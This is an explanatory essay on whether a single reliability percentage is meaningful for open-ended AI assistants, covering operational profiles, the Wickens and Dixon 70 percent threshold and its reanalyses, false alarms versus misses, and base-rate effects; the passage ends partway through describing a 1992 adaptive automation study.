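# Is a single reliability figure meaningful for open-ended AI assistants?

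## What does a reliability figure state, and what does it take for granted?

A reliability figure is a single number for how often a system does what its users require. Engineers calculate such figures for pumps, smoke detectors and telephone exchanges. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use them to predict when an automated aid will help or hinder the person relying on it. People now want the same kind of figure for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, but it is much less obvious what that figure would be a percentage of.

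An open-ended AI assistant is an AI system that accepts requests of any kind in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to reply in text. One person might ask the assistant to make a blunt email to a landlord sound polite, another to say which values in a page of blood-test results look worrying, and a third to write a short program that renames four thousand photographs by date. The third person can test whether the program works, and a doctor could check the reading of the blood test, but there is no answer key for a polite email. Skill at one of these jobs also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the performance of such general-purpose systems "jagged" because in early 2026 the leading ones could answer expert-level science questions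 but still made mistakes on some tasks that look simpler, such as counting the objects in a picture.

### Counting right answers

The human factors measure is easiest to see in a warning system. A smoke detector can sound or stay silent, and there can be a fire or no fire, which makes four possible outcomes. Sounding during a fire is a hit (H), and silence during a fire is a miss (M). Sounding when nothing burns is a false alarm (FA), and silence when nothing burns is a correct rejection (CR). Reliability is then the share of all cases that the system got right:

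reliability = (H + CR) / (H + CR + M + FA)

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, applied this formula from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon to the Conflict Probe. This software warns air traffic controllers up to twenty minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Hits, misses and false alarms were easy enough to list, but correct rejections were not, because on any busy day the software rightly gives no warning about a great many pairs of aircraft.

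The engineers whose data Rein and colleagues used counted a pair of aircraft as an encounter if the two came within 25 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically at the same moment, and as a real conflict if they came within 5 miles and 1,000 feet. Traffic recordings from the Washington control centre gave about 17,000 encounters. Among 30 trial versions, the best score was 0.964 with every correct rejection counted and 0.192 with none counted. For Chicago traffic, the corresponding scores were 0.948 and 0.244.

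Both ways of counting are defensible. A controller would not worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart, so a system's silence about them should count for very little. But a score that gives no credit at all for silence ignores most of what a good warning system does. Rein and colleagues concluded that arithmetic could not settle how to count, and that controllers would have to say which encounters belong in the test.

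### Operation without failure

Software engineers start from a different definition. The standard one, given in Lyu's *Introduction* to the 1996 *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering*, is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Lyu allows time to be counted in program runs or transactions instead of hours, and for a system that answers requests, the request is a natural unit. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to language models as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure.

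A reliability figure depends heavily on how many requests it covers. If each request succeeds with probability p, and no request affects another, the chance that n requests in a row all succeed is p^n. An assistant that is 95 percent reliable per request is therefore about 36 percent reliable per batch of twenty (0.95^20). This formula no longer holds in a long conversation, where an early mistake can spoil later answers.

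In machine learning, accuracy is narrower than reliability. Accuracy is the share of correct answers a system has given on a fixed set of test questions, whereas reliability is a claim about how the system will answer its users' future requests. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that many test sets deliberately favour hard questions because these expose weaknesses. Such test sets are good for finding faults and comparing models, but they match everyday requests poorly. An accuracy score can support a reliability claim only if someone shows that the test questions resemble the intended use.

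Safety is also a separate matter, because it concerns harm, regardless of the number of failures. An assistant that answers 99 out of 100 medical questions correctly but recommends a lethal dose in the other is reliable by most standards but clearly unsafe. An assistant that declines half of all requests may be quite safe, but it is no use for those requests.

### Why the mix of requests matters

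Software failures can be described with probabilities even though software does not wear out and a conventional program with a fault will fail on the same input every time. Zhao explains that the uncertainty comes partly from not knowing which inputs trigger the fault and partly from not knowing which inputs will turn up. Zhao cites an old study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A program with many faults can therefore be reliable if its users rarely enter the inputs that trigger them.

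A system's operational profile lists the kinds of requests it receives in actual use and how often each occurs. The software engineer John Musa explained how to build and use one in a 1993 article in *IEEE Software*. Industry was already using such profiles by then. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) used one to guide the testing of a large industrial system, and attributed the gap between the reliability its makers expected and the reliability they measured in beta testing to a difference in profile.

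The profile enters the reliability figure as a set of weights. Take every possible request, mark it 1 if the system handles it properly and 0 if it fails, multiply by the probability that the request occurs, and add up the results. Nobody can do this request by request for an assistant, so the practical course is to sort requests into task classes, groups that one agrees to treat as alike. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of use that fall in each class, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the success rates within them, then

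R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where the shares wᵢ add up to 1.

An assistant may answer the same question differently on different days, so each sᵢ is itself an average over repeated attempts and over the ways people phrase the request.

For example, suppose two people use an assistant that succeeds on 95 percent of requests to rewrite a text and 60 percent of questions about tax.

| User | Share of rewriting | Share of tax questions | Overall figure |
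|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 91.5% |
| Bookkeeper | 20% | 80% | 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 67% |

The two use the same assistant, but its reliability is above roughly 70 percent for one and below it for the other. According to a well-known finding in human factors, aids below that level tend to make performance worse. If the two send equally many requests, a company that pooled their records would publish a figure of 79 percent, which is accurate for the pooled requests but for neither of them. Changing only the mix of requests could produce any figure from 60 to 95 percent.

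Every overall figure is a weighted average of this kind, even if nobody wrote the weights down. In the average score on a test set, for example, each type of question is weighted by how many questions of that type the test's makers happened to include.

### What has to hold for one figure to be enough

Someone who quotes a single reliability figure for others to rely on assumes that the cases can be counted, that people agree on what counts as a failure, that the mix of cases stays stable, and that the system doesn't change. These assumptions nearly hold for a smoke detector in a hallway, but all four are doubtful for an open-ended assistant.

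An assistant's successes are hard to count because its work has no natural unit. If a user objects to two wrong answers and then gets a right one, that could count as one success in one job or one success in three replies. Zhao gives the example of a customer who takes a billing dispute to a support assistant over several messages. Anyone scoring it must first decide where the dispute begins and ends, and what to do if the customer gives up halfway. Long documents raise the same problem that the air traffic engineers had with correct rejections. A sixty-sentence summary with one false date could count as one failed summary or as fifty-nine successes out of sixty.

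The meaning of failure is also unclear. Lyu offers two standards, departure from the written specification and departure from what the user expected. An assistant seldom has a specification that covers a given request, so the standard is usually the user's expectations, which vary. A date in a summary is right or wrong for everybody, but an email that one reader finds suitably warm can seem grovelling to another. The figure also depends on how refusals are counted. An assistant that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 12 has a reliability of 80 percent if declining counts as failure, 92 percent if declining is acceptable, and 91 percent if the declined questions are excluded. The choice of judge matters too, because human raters disagree with one another, and language models that grade answers can, as Zhao notes, favour longer answers or their own.

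Even in air traffic control, where a conflict is defined exactly in miles and feet, changing the definition of an error changed the score. The Conflict Probe hardly ever missed a conflict outright, so the engineers counted a late warning as a miss. They also let an encounter count as partly a conflict, depending on how close the aircraft came, and a prediction count as partly made. With these partial values, the lower of the two best Washington scores rose from 0.192 to 0.330.

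There is now a good deal of data on the mix of cases, but it is hard to find a stable profile in it. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) put the number of people using ChatGPT at more than a billion. The leading uses were practical guidance, writing and searching for information. Multimedia requests, such as making or analysing a picture, had climbed to 7.8 percent of messages worldwide and to more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. People at work were more than twice as likely as people outside work to want the assistant to produce something or carry out a task. These figures come from *Signals individual data*, OpenAI's running collection of data from accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out company accounts and the coding product Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

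The mix of uses also changes over time and differs between countries. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, an account of OpenAI's earlier usage study, reports that searching for information grew from 14 to 24 percent of use, while writing fell from 36 percent. In the formula, the growth in searching moves one weight by ten points without changing any success rate. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found less practical guidance, and more writing and self-expression, in a sample of Australian conversations than in OpenAI's worldwide data. The sample came from a public collection of chat logs, so some of the gap may reflect whose conversations were included.

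These categories are also far too broad to serve as task classes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that "Seeking Information" includes interpreting symptoms, celebrity trivia and points of law, and there is little reason to expect one success rate across all three. A finer list only partly solves the problem. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) sorted conversations into 26 topics, but its single topic for mathematical calculation covers both splitting a restaurant bill and solving a differential equation. The published data are good evidence of breadth of use, but they are not yet an operational profile that could be multiplied by success rates, and working one out for a particular group of users is a task in itself.

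Finally, the system can change. A single product combines a language model with hidden instructions, settings that govern how it picks its words, search tools, filters and a mechanism that decides which model handles which request, and the provider can alter any of these overnight. Zhao cites 2023 work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Such changes can raise one user's figure and lower another's. Suppose an update takes the invented assistant from 95 to 98 percent on rewriting and from 60 to 50 percent on tax. The office manager's figure rises from 91.5 to 93.2 percent, and the bookkeeper's falls from 67 to just under 60 percent.

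## Where does the 70 percent threshold come from, and how firm is it?

The 70 percent figure comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a 2007 review by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. Diagnostic automation is any device that infers the state of the world from raw information, such as whether an engine is failing or a suitcase contains a knife. Wickens and Dixon collected experiments that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one. They wanted to find the reliability at which an aid stops making performance worse and starts to improve it.

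### The 2007 calculation

Wickens and Dixon used only experiments that met four conditions, which Rein and colleagues list:

1. People could see all the raw information that the aid used, and the aid did not get in the way of their seeing it.
2. The experiment included unaided work as well as work with an aid that sometimes made mistakes.
3. The published account gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.
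4. People had met the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it was not perfect.

Later papers disagree about how many studies Wickens and Dixon used. Rein and colleagues count 16, but *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) gives 22. Rein and colleagues count 35 comparisons of aided with unaided work in their 16 studies, because many of the studies tested several levels of reliability or measured both errors and speed.

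Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison an impact score. An aid scored 1 if people did significantly better with it than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. (By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty.) A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. For example, if people did worse with an 80 percent reliable aid than with no aid, and worse still with a 60 percent reliable aid, the 80 percent aid scored −1 and the 60 percent aid scored −2.

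They then fitted a straight line to the 35 scores to show how impact changed with reliability. The line sloped upward and crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70. Rein and colleagues give the 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the data, as 0.63 to 0.77, while Onnasch and colleagues give it as 0.65 to 0.75.

The threshold is the point where an average trend across many different tasks passes from harm to benefit, and it was not measured for any particular aid. Impact scores are also a crude way to find it, because they don't reflect the size of an effect. A trivial difference can be statistically significant in an experiment with hundreds of participants, and a large one can fail to be significant with ten.

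### A stricter reanalysis

Rein and colleagues needed a standard for their aircraft conflict software, so they redid the calculation using the size of each effect. They kept the four conditions for including a study but applied them more strictly. Several of the original studies had no comparable test of unaided work. Others had compared unaided work only with an average over several levels of reliability, so they could not show the effect of any one level. Nine of the original studies met the stricter standard. Rein and colleagues added three that Wickens and Dixon had not used, which gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

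The measure of size was Cohen's d, which is the average performance with the aid minus the average without it, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results spread). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means that people did better without the aid. The line that best fitted the 34 comparisons was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

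For an aid that is right 65 percent of the time, the equation gives d = 7.11 × 0.65 − 4.64 = −0.02, or practically no effect. At the well-known 70 percent threshold, d is 0.34, a small to moderate benefit, so by this equation such an aid is already worth having. At 90 percent, d is 1.76, which is very large.

But the equation is a poor guide to any single aid, because reliability accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in how much the aids helped (R² = 0.24). To test how much the crossover point depended on which comparisons were included, Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from the 34, allowing repeats, and fitted a new line to each. The 95 percent interval for the crossover point ran from 0.39 to 0.72. The low end is hardly believable, since people would do better to take the opposite of the advice from an aid that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 39 percent of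 the time. Two very large effects from one visual search study also strongly influenced the line. Without them, R² fell to 0.13 and the crossover point to 0.62.

The results near the threshold show how much the equation leaves out. The table lists every comparison in Rein and colleagues' data for aids between 60 and 71 percent reliable, beside the value the equation gives.

| Reliability | Task and participants | Effect measured (d) | Effect from the equation (d) |
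|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Simulated aircraft flight, students | −2.37, −2.23, −1.01, 0.37 | −0.37 |
| 64% | Operating unmanned aircraft, pilots and students | −0.78, −0.68, −0.43, −0.42 | −0.09 |
| 67% | Artificial visual search | 2.89, 3.23 | 0.12 |
| 67% | Air traffic control, certified controllers | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 70% | Helicopter flight, pilots | 0.00, 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 71% | Driving a car, experienced drivers | 1.07 | 0.41 |

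An aid that was right about two-thirds of the time greatly helped people doing a visual search, made no difference to air traffic controllers, and hindered people operating unmanned aircraft.

Rein and colleagues' most serious caution is that the evidence of harm comes from only two of the 12 studies. Those two found nine negative effects, only four of them statistically significant. Both came from Dixon and Wickens's research group and used very similar flying tasks. Every effect in the other ten studies was zero or positive, so without those two there would be no crossover point to interpolate. The original review had a slightly broader base, with five studies that reported significant harm, but three of the five lacked a direct comparison with unaided work.

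The data therefore give reasonable support to the idea that more reliable aids tend to help more, but far less support to the claim that aids start to do harm below about 70 percent.

### Why the threshold should move

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that one threshold could serve for everybody. Suppose a person working alone gets a share a of cases right, and an aid gets a share r right. If the person follows the aid in a share q of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and otherwise relies on their own judgment, then

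joint performance = qr + (1 − q)a = a + q(r − a)

In this simple model, the aid helps if its reliability, r, is greater than the person's own success rate, a, and harms if r is smaller. The bookkeeper in the earlier example, whose assistant was 67 percent reliable, would do better with it if they could get only half of those requests right alone, and worse if they could get 90 percent right.

An aid also takes up attention. If this distraction lowers performance by an amount c, the aid helps only when r is greater than a + c/q. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time alone, follows the aid in half of all cases and loses 3 percentage points to the distraction needs an aid that is more than 66 percent reliable. For someone who is right 85 percent of the time alone, the threshold rises to 91 percent.

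Competing tasks can make that harm much larger. In Rein and colleagues' data, all nine negative effects came from experiments in which people juggled several tasks, and the researchers measured the effect on a secondary task. In the 19 comparisons with only one task, people always performed at least slightly better with the aid. But none of those 19 involved an aid that was less than 67 percent reliable, so the harm could be due to the workload, the lower reliability or both.

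People adjust how much they depend on an aid, but not enough. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe summarised earlier experiments in which an aid more reliable than the person improved the pair's performance, but by less than if the person had always followed it. When reliability drops below about 75 percent, people may keep depending on the aid even though they would do better to ignore it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports the opposite mistake with good aids. People depend more on aids that are more reliable, but the more reliable the aid, the further they fall short of the dependence it would justify.

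Depending on a poor aid is sometimes reasonable, because it can free attention for something more important. Checking the aid protects accuracy but takes time from other tasks. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled earlier studies of how people respond to alarms and found that they checked the raw information more often when the automation performed worse. An unreliable aid can therefore leave someone with almost as much work as before, plus the work of monitoring the aid.

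### Later tests of the threshold

Onnasch and colleagues tested the 70 percent level directly. They gave 65 engineering students a computer simulation with three simultaneous tasks: keeping a moving cursor on target with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks, and watching four engine gauges for malfunctions. One group watched the gauges unaided. Each of the other four had a warning light with a different detection rate: 68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 percent of the malfunctions. The least reliable light missed 5 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block.

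All four groups with the light, including the one whose light was below the supposed threshold, caught more malfunctions than the unaided group. Students in that group caught about three-quarters of the malfunctions their light missed, which made up for much of its weakness. By the last of three blocks, the four aided groups did not differ significantly in detection.

Eye-tracking showed that the aid did not save attention, since students with the 68.75 percent light spent about as much time looking at the gauges as students with no light. The students with the light began as the best group at the joystick task, but they got worse while the others improved, and by the end everyone was at about the same level. In an earlier account of the experiment, *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey concluded that the results partially supported a cut-off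 at around 70 percent. That seems fair as a threshold for whether an aid saves effort. The experiment did not find that students did worse with the aid than without it, although they worked for only half an hour and might have tired later.

The percentages are also hard to compare because they measure reliability differently. Onnasch and colleagues defined the warning light's reliability as the share of malfunctions it signalled, while the formula behind the 2007 threshold also counts correct silence when nothing is wrong. Because the light never gave a false alarm, missing 5 malfunctions in 16 would give it a score above 68.75 percent on that formula. How far above depends on how one counts the quiet periods.

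Two other experiments found different break-even points. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues asked people to identify types of vehicle with aids that were 90, 70 or 50 percent reliable. The 70 percent aid helped, while the 50 percent aid hindered people slightly, though not significantly. Xu and colleagues estimated that an aid around 55 percent reliable would have no effect. The benefit was in speed, and people's overall accuracy did not improve.

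In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students sort shapes into near-circles and ellipses, either alone or with advice that was 82 or 50 percent reliable. Although 82 percent is well above any proposed threshold, students with that aid were no faster on average than they were alone. With the 50 percent aid, they were slower. On hard shapes, students were about as fast with the better aid as without it. On easy shapes, they were around 15 milliseconds faster alone, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Judging an easy shape takes a fraction of a second, so an aid can save very little time.

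Zhang and colleagues still cite the 2007 review for a critical threshold "in the range of 70–75%", up from the original 70%. Their own results, and those of Xu and colleagues, fit better with the simple model above, in which the crossover point depends on the task and on how well people do it alone.

### Who does better alone

Two much larger reviews make the same comparison with modern AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The review's measure was Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

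On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). In many of these experiments, then, the person did better with the AI's help, but the AI would have done better still without the person. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the AI could have done the job unsupervised, which law, ethics or safety may rule out.

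The results depended on whether the AI or the person was better alone. When the AI was better, the pair did much better than people alone (g = 0.74) but fell well short of the AI alone (g = −0.54). When people were better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). The simple model above would not predict this last result, because under it an aid worse than the person should always do harm.

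Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did several tasks with the same screen layout and with AI of the same accuracy, 73 percent. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with AI. People identifying birds from pictures were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with AI. If they had followed the AI at random, the result for birds should have been between 73 and 81 percent. To reach 90, they must have followed it mostly on the pictures where it was right and they would have been wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI over themselves. If this hypothesis is right, a fixed crossover point can be wrong in both directions, because a skilled person may gain from a rather poor aid, and an unskilled person using a good aid may do worse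 than the aid would alone.

The newest figures cover generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code, so they are closer to today's assistants. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find published experiments and extract their data, and will add new experiments as they appear. By October 2026, the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall results were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

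Again, the strongest predictor of whether AI helped was whether the person or the AI did better alone. People gained by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. This is less encouraging for skilled people than the 2024 result. However, Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits, which can be a sign that experiments with disappointing results went unpublished.

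The results varied enormously between experiments, so an average benefit of 0.53 doesn't mean that AI will help a particular person with a particular task. Both reviews suggest it is better to ask whether an assistant does the task better than that person would, rather than whether it is more than 70 percent reliable.

### Does the threshold apply to open-ended assistants?

Suppose an accountant asks an assistant to flag any invoices in a stack that look fraudulent. The accountant could check the invoices without the assistant, can count its right and wrong flags, and can first test it on a few old cases. The assistant is then an ordinary diagnostic aid, and the 2007 finding applies to it loosely, as it does to any other. Most requests to an assistant are less like the experiments Wickens and Dixon reviewed.

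In those experiments, people could see all the raw information that the aid used, which allowed them to make up for a poor aid. Onnasch and colleagues' students caught three-quarters of the malfunctions that the warning light missed, which they could not have done with the gauges covered. Someone who asks an assistant to soften an email also has the raw information, because the original is in front of them. But someone who asks about tax law because they don't know it gets an answer that draws on the model's training or on web pages they will never open.

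The experiments also measured how well people did unaided, but many requests to an assistant have no sensible equivalent of that measurement. Someone who can't program has no success rate at writing a program to rename four thousand photographs. Their real alternative may be to rename the photographs by hand, ask a colleague or leave them as they are. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 review leaves out tasks that people can do only with AI. Researchers can measure unaided performance on tasks they choose, as they did in all 420 papers in *AutoAnalysis*. But a person may be excellent at letters and hopeless at spreadsheets, so even one user may not have a single crossover point.

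Wickens and Dixon also needed to know what share of cases the aid got right. One can calculate this for the invoices, where every flag is either correct or a false alarm, but not for a letter of condolence, which doesn't fit either category. Researchers who study open-ended work often score its quality instead. However, a quality score of 7 out of 10 is not a reliability of 70 percent, and the 2007 review does not cover what such a score would mean for the person relying on the letter.

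The remaining condition was that people should have encountered the aid's errors or at least know that it makes them. Assistants commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which technically satisfies this condition. But the condition was meant to keep people's expectations roughly in line with the aid's performance, and a general warning does little to achieve that. Students whose single warning light was 68.75 percent reliable estimated its reliability at 67 percent on average, after twenty minutes of seeing it succeed and fail at the same small task. Someone who has watched an assistant rewrite fifty emails well has learned very little about how often it gets tax questions wrong, and may not discover those errors until long after acting on the answers.

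## Was one figure enough even for classical automation?

Two aids with the same reliability can have very different effects, which the 2007 threshold doesn't take into account. The data that Rein and colleagues analysed included two aids from the same experiment that were both 60 percent reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. On one measure, people did far worse with the aid prone to false alarms than with no aid (d = −2.37). They did slightly better with the aid prone to misses than with none (d = 0.37), although Rein and colleagues had to estimate that value from incomplete data.

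### Two aids, both 60 percent reliable

In the experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, and students had to press a key if the reading left it, which happened in half the trials. One group had no help, another had a spoken alarm that was always right, and the other two had alarms that were wrong in 32 of 80 trials.

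| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| Correct rejections | 8 | 40 |
| Reliability | 48/80 = 60% | 48/80 = 60% |
| Positive predictive value (share of alarms that were true) | 40/72 = 56% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Negative predictive value (share of silences that were right) | 8/8 = 100% | 40/72 = 56% |

A student with the first aid could safely ignore the gauge until the alarm sounded, but then had to check it, because the alarm was wrong almost half the time. A student with the second aid could press the key as soon as the alarm sounded, but had to watch the gauge the rest of the time. A student could not tell from the 60 percent figure which strategy to use.

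Students without an aid took 0.82 seconds on average to report a failure. Those with the miss-prone aid took about as long, 0.88 seconds, but those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.91 seconds. The false-alarm group was also worse than the other two at telling failures from normal readings, and accepted 35 percent of the false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5 percent of the failures their aid missed.

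On these averages, the miss-prone aid was about as good as no aid at all, so we can conclude little from the small benefit of 0.37. The difference between the two aids is better supported, although each group had only seven or eight students.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer had already suggested that people trust a warning system in two separate ways. The idea came out of *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment in which students only partly adjusted to how good a warning was and kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Meyer set out the distinction in full in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting as if something is wrong when an alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on as if all is well when there is no alarm.

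In theory, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value. For example, someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast has good reason to doubt its alarms, but no reason to suspect a fire when it is silent.

Dixon and colleagues found that this held for misses but not for false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid complied fully, reporting a failure 0.37 seconds after a true alarm, about as fast as students whose alarm was always right. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also stopped relying on the aid when it was silent, even though it never missed a failure. On trials with no alarm, they steered worse than students with the perfect alarm, a sign they were still watching the gauge.

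One possible explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A person who hears an alarm and finds nothing wrong knows at once that the aid has failed, but may never find out about a miss. After enough false alarms, they may decide the aid is bad.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this explanation by making both errors equally obvious. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures. A red cue before a picture meant that a 3 was probably there, and a green cue meant that it probably was not. After each answer, the students learned whether they had been right. The researchers measured how much each cue changed the students' readiness to report a 3, compared with pictures that had no cue.

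Making the green cue more accurate, from 75 to 95 percent, did not change how students responded to the red one. But the accuracy of the red cue affected reliance on the green. When the red cue was right 95 percent of the time, students relied on the green cue, which was right 90 percent of the time. When the red cue was right only 75 percent of the time, they showed no reliance on the green cue, although it was just as accurate. This doesn't fit the simple version of the explanation, because both errors were now easy to see. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them unwilling to relax.

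Other experiments suggest that designers should prefer false alarms to misses, contrary to what these results might imply. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while watching for nearby aircraft, with an alert that was right in 60 of 80 cases, or 75 percent, in both of two experiments. Its 20 errors were 10 false alarms and 10 misses in the first experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the second. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but they steered better and spotted conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that the extra false alarms were justified because misses seemed to do more harm.

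In a third case from Rein and colleagues' data, people operated unmanned aircraft with aids that were 64 percent reliable. The aid prone to false alarms had effects of −0.78 and −0.42, and the aid prone to misses −0.43 and −0.68, so neither was clearly worse.

The proportion of false alarms may explain some of the disagreement. People may put up with false alarms until they become too common. In Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, 42 of 58 alerts (72 percent) were true, compared with 56 percent for the aid that did badly in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. None of these differences would show in the reliability figure.

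The same distinction applies when someone asks an AI assistant to mark the risky clauses in a contract. If they study the marked clauses and skim the rest, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but a miss could leave them bound by a clause they never read properly. A miss is less risky for a lawyer who will read every clause anyway.

### How rare events distort the score

The best trial versions of the Conflict Probe, the air traffic software described earlier, scored 0.964 when every correct rejection was counted and 0.192 when none were. The best positive predictive value was 0.198, so even at that level about four out of five warnings were false.

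Such different scores are possible because conflicts are rare. The best versions caught 91 percent of conflicts and gave false warnings about only 3.5 percent of harmless encounters. Suppose that a single version did both, and that 160 of the roughly 17,000 encounters were real conflicts, which is about the number that fits the published rates. The results would then be:

- Hits: 0.91 × 160 = 146
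- Misses: 160 − 146 = 14
- False alarms: 0.035 × 16,840 = 589
- Correct rejections: 16,840 − 589 = 16,251

From these four counts,

reliability with every correct rejection = (146 + 16,251) / 17,000 = 96.5%

reliability with no correct rejections = 146 / (146 + 14 + 589) = 19.5%

positive predictive value = 146 / (146 + 589) = 19.9%

The software is unlikely to give a false warning about any one harmless encounter, but harmless encounters outnumber conflicts by more than a hundred to one. It therefore gives four false warnings for each true one.

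Software that never gave a warning would do even better on the first measure. It would miss all 160 conflicts but be right about the other 16,840 encounters, a reliability of 99.1 percent.

The choice of cases can also put the same software on either side of the 70 percent threshold. Its reliability would be 65.5 percent if controllers counted only 1,000 of the correct rejections as close enough to matter, and 78.1 percent if they counted 2,000. Real studies do differ in which cases they count. Engineers studying Chicago traffic used wider limits for an encounter, 30 miles and 5,000 feet, than those studying Washington traffic, so the scores for the two centres are not strictly comparable.

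The base rate is the share of cases in which there is something to detect. The table shows the effect of changing the base rate while the software still catches 91 percent of conflicts and gives false warnings for 3.5 percent of harmless encounters.

| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 cases | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Reliability | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,550 | 175 | 93.8% | 96% |
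| 10% | 910 | 315 | 96.0% | 74% |
| 1% | 91 | 347 | 96.4% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 350 | 96.5% | 3% |

As conflicts become rarer, reliability rises slightly, but the positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are true) falls sharply. Recorded traffic contains few conflicts because controllers prevent most of them, so the engineers shifted flight times to create more. This made the base rate in the Washington data artificial, and the share of true warnings on an ordinary day could be quite different.

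*Humans and Automation*, an influential 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, attributes much of people's neglect of useful automation to false alarms. Designers often fail to consider the base rate when setting an alarm's sensitivity. The accountant who asks an assistant to flag fraudulent invoices could have the same problem. If one invoice in a thousand is fraudulent and the assistant makes errors at the rates in the table, it will be 96.5 percent reliable but flag about 38 honest invoices for every fraudulent one.

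Whether that is acceptable depends on how long an invoice takes to check and how much a fraud would cost. The same is true in air traffic control, where Rein and colleagues could not say whether the best trial version's four false warnings for each true one were too many. The current software gave about nine.

In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) then tried the software with eight air traffic controllers. Technical problems made the alerts unreliable in more sessions than planned. The controllers still used the alerts that appeared on the main radar display, and performed better with them. They found the large number of yellow alerts, a lower level of warning than red, distracting. But they wanted some information about pairs of aircraft that would only nearly come too close, and strict scoring would count a warning about such a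 pair as a false alarm.

### When reliability changes over time

A single figure also averages over time, and people respond differently when automation's reliability is steady than when it changes. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three tasks. They steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while automation monitored four gauges and corrected any malfunction it detected. The participants knew the automation would miss some malfunctions, and they had to catch those themselves.

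There were 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For some people, the automation always caught 14 of them (87.5 percent), and for others it always caught 9 (56.25 percent). For the rest, it switched between the two levels each block, averaging about 72 percent.

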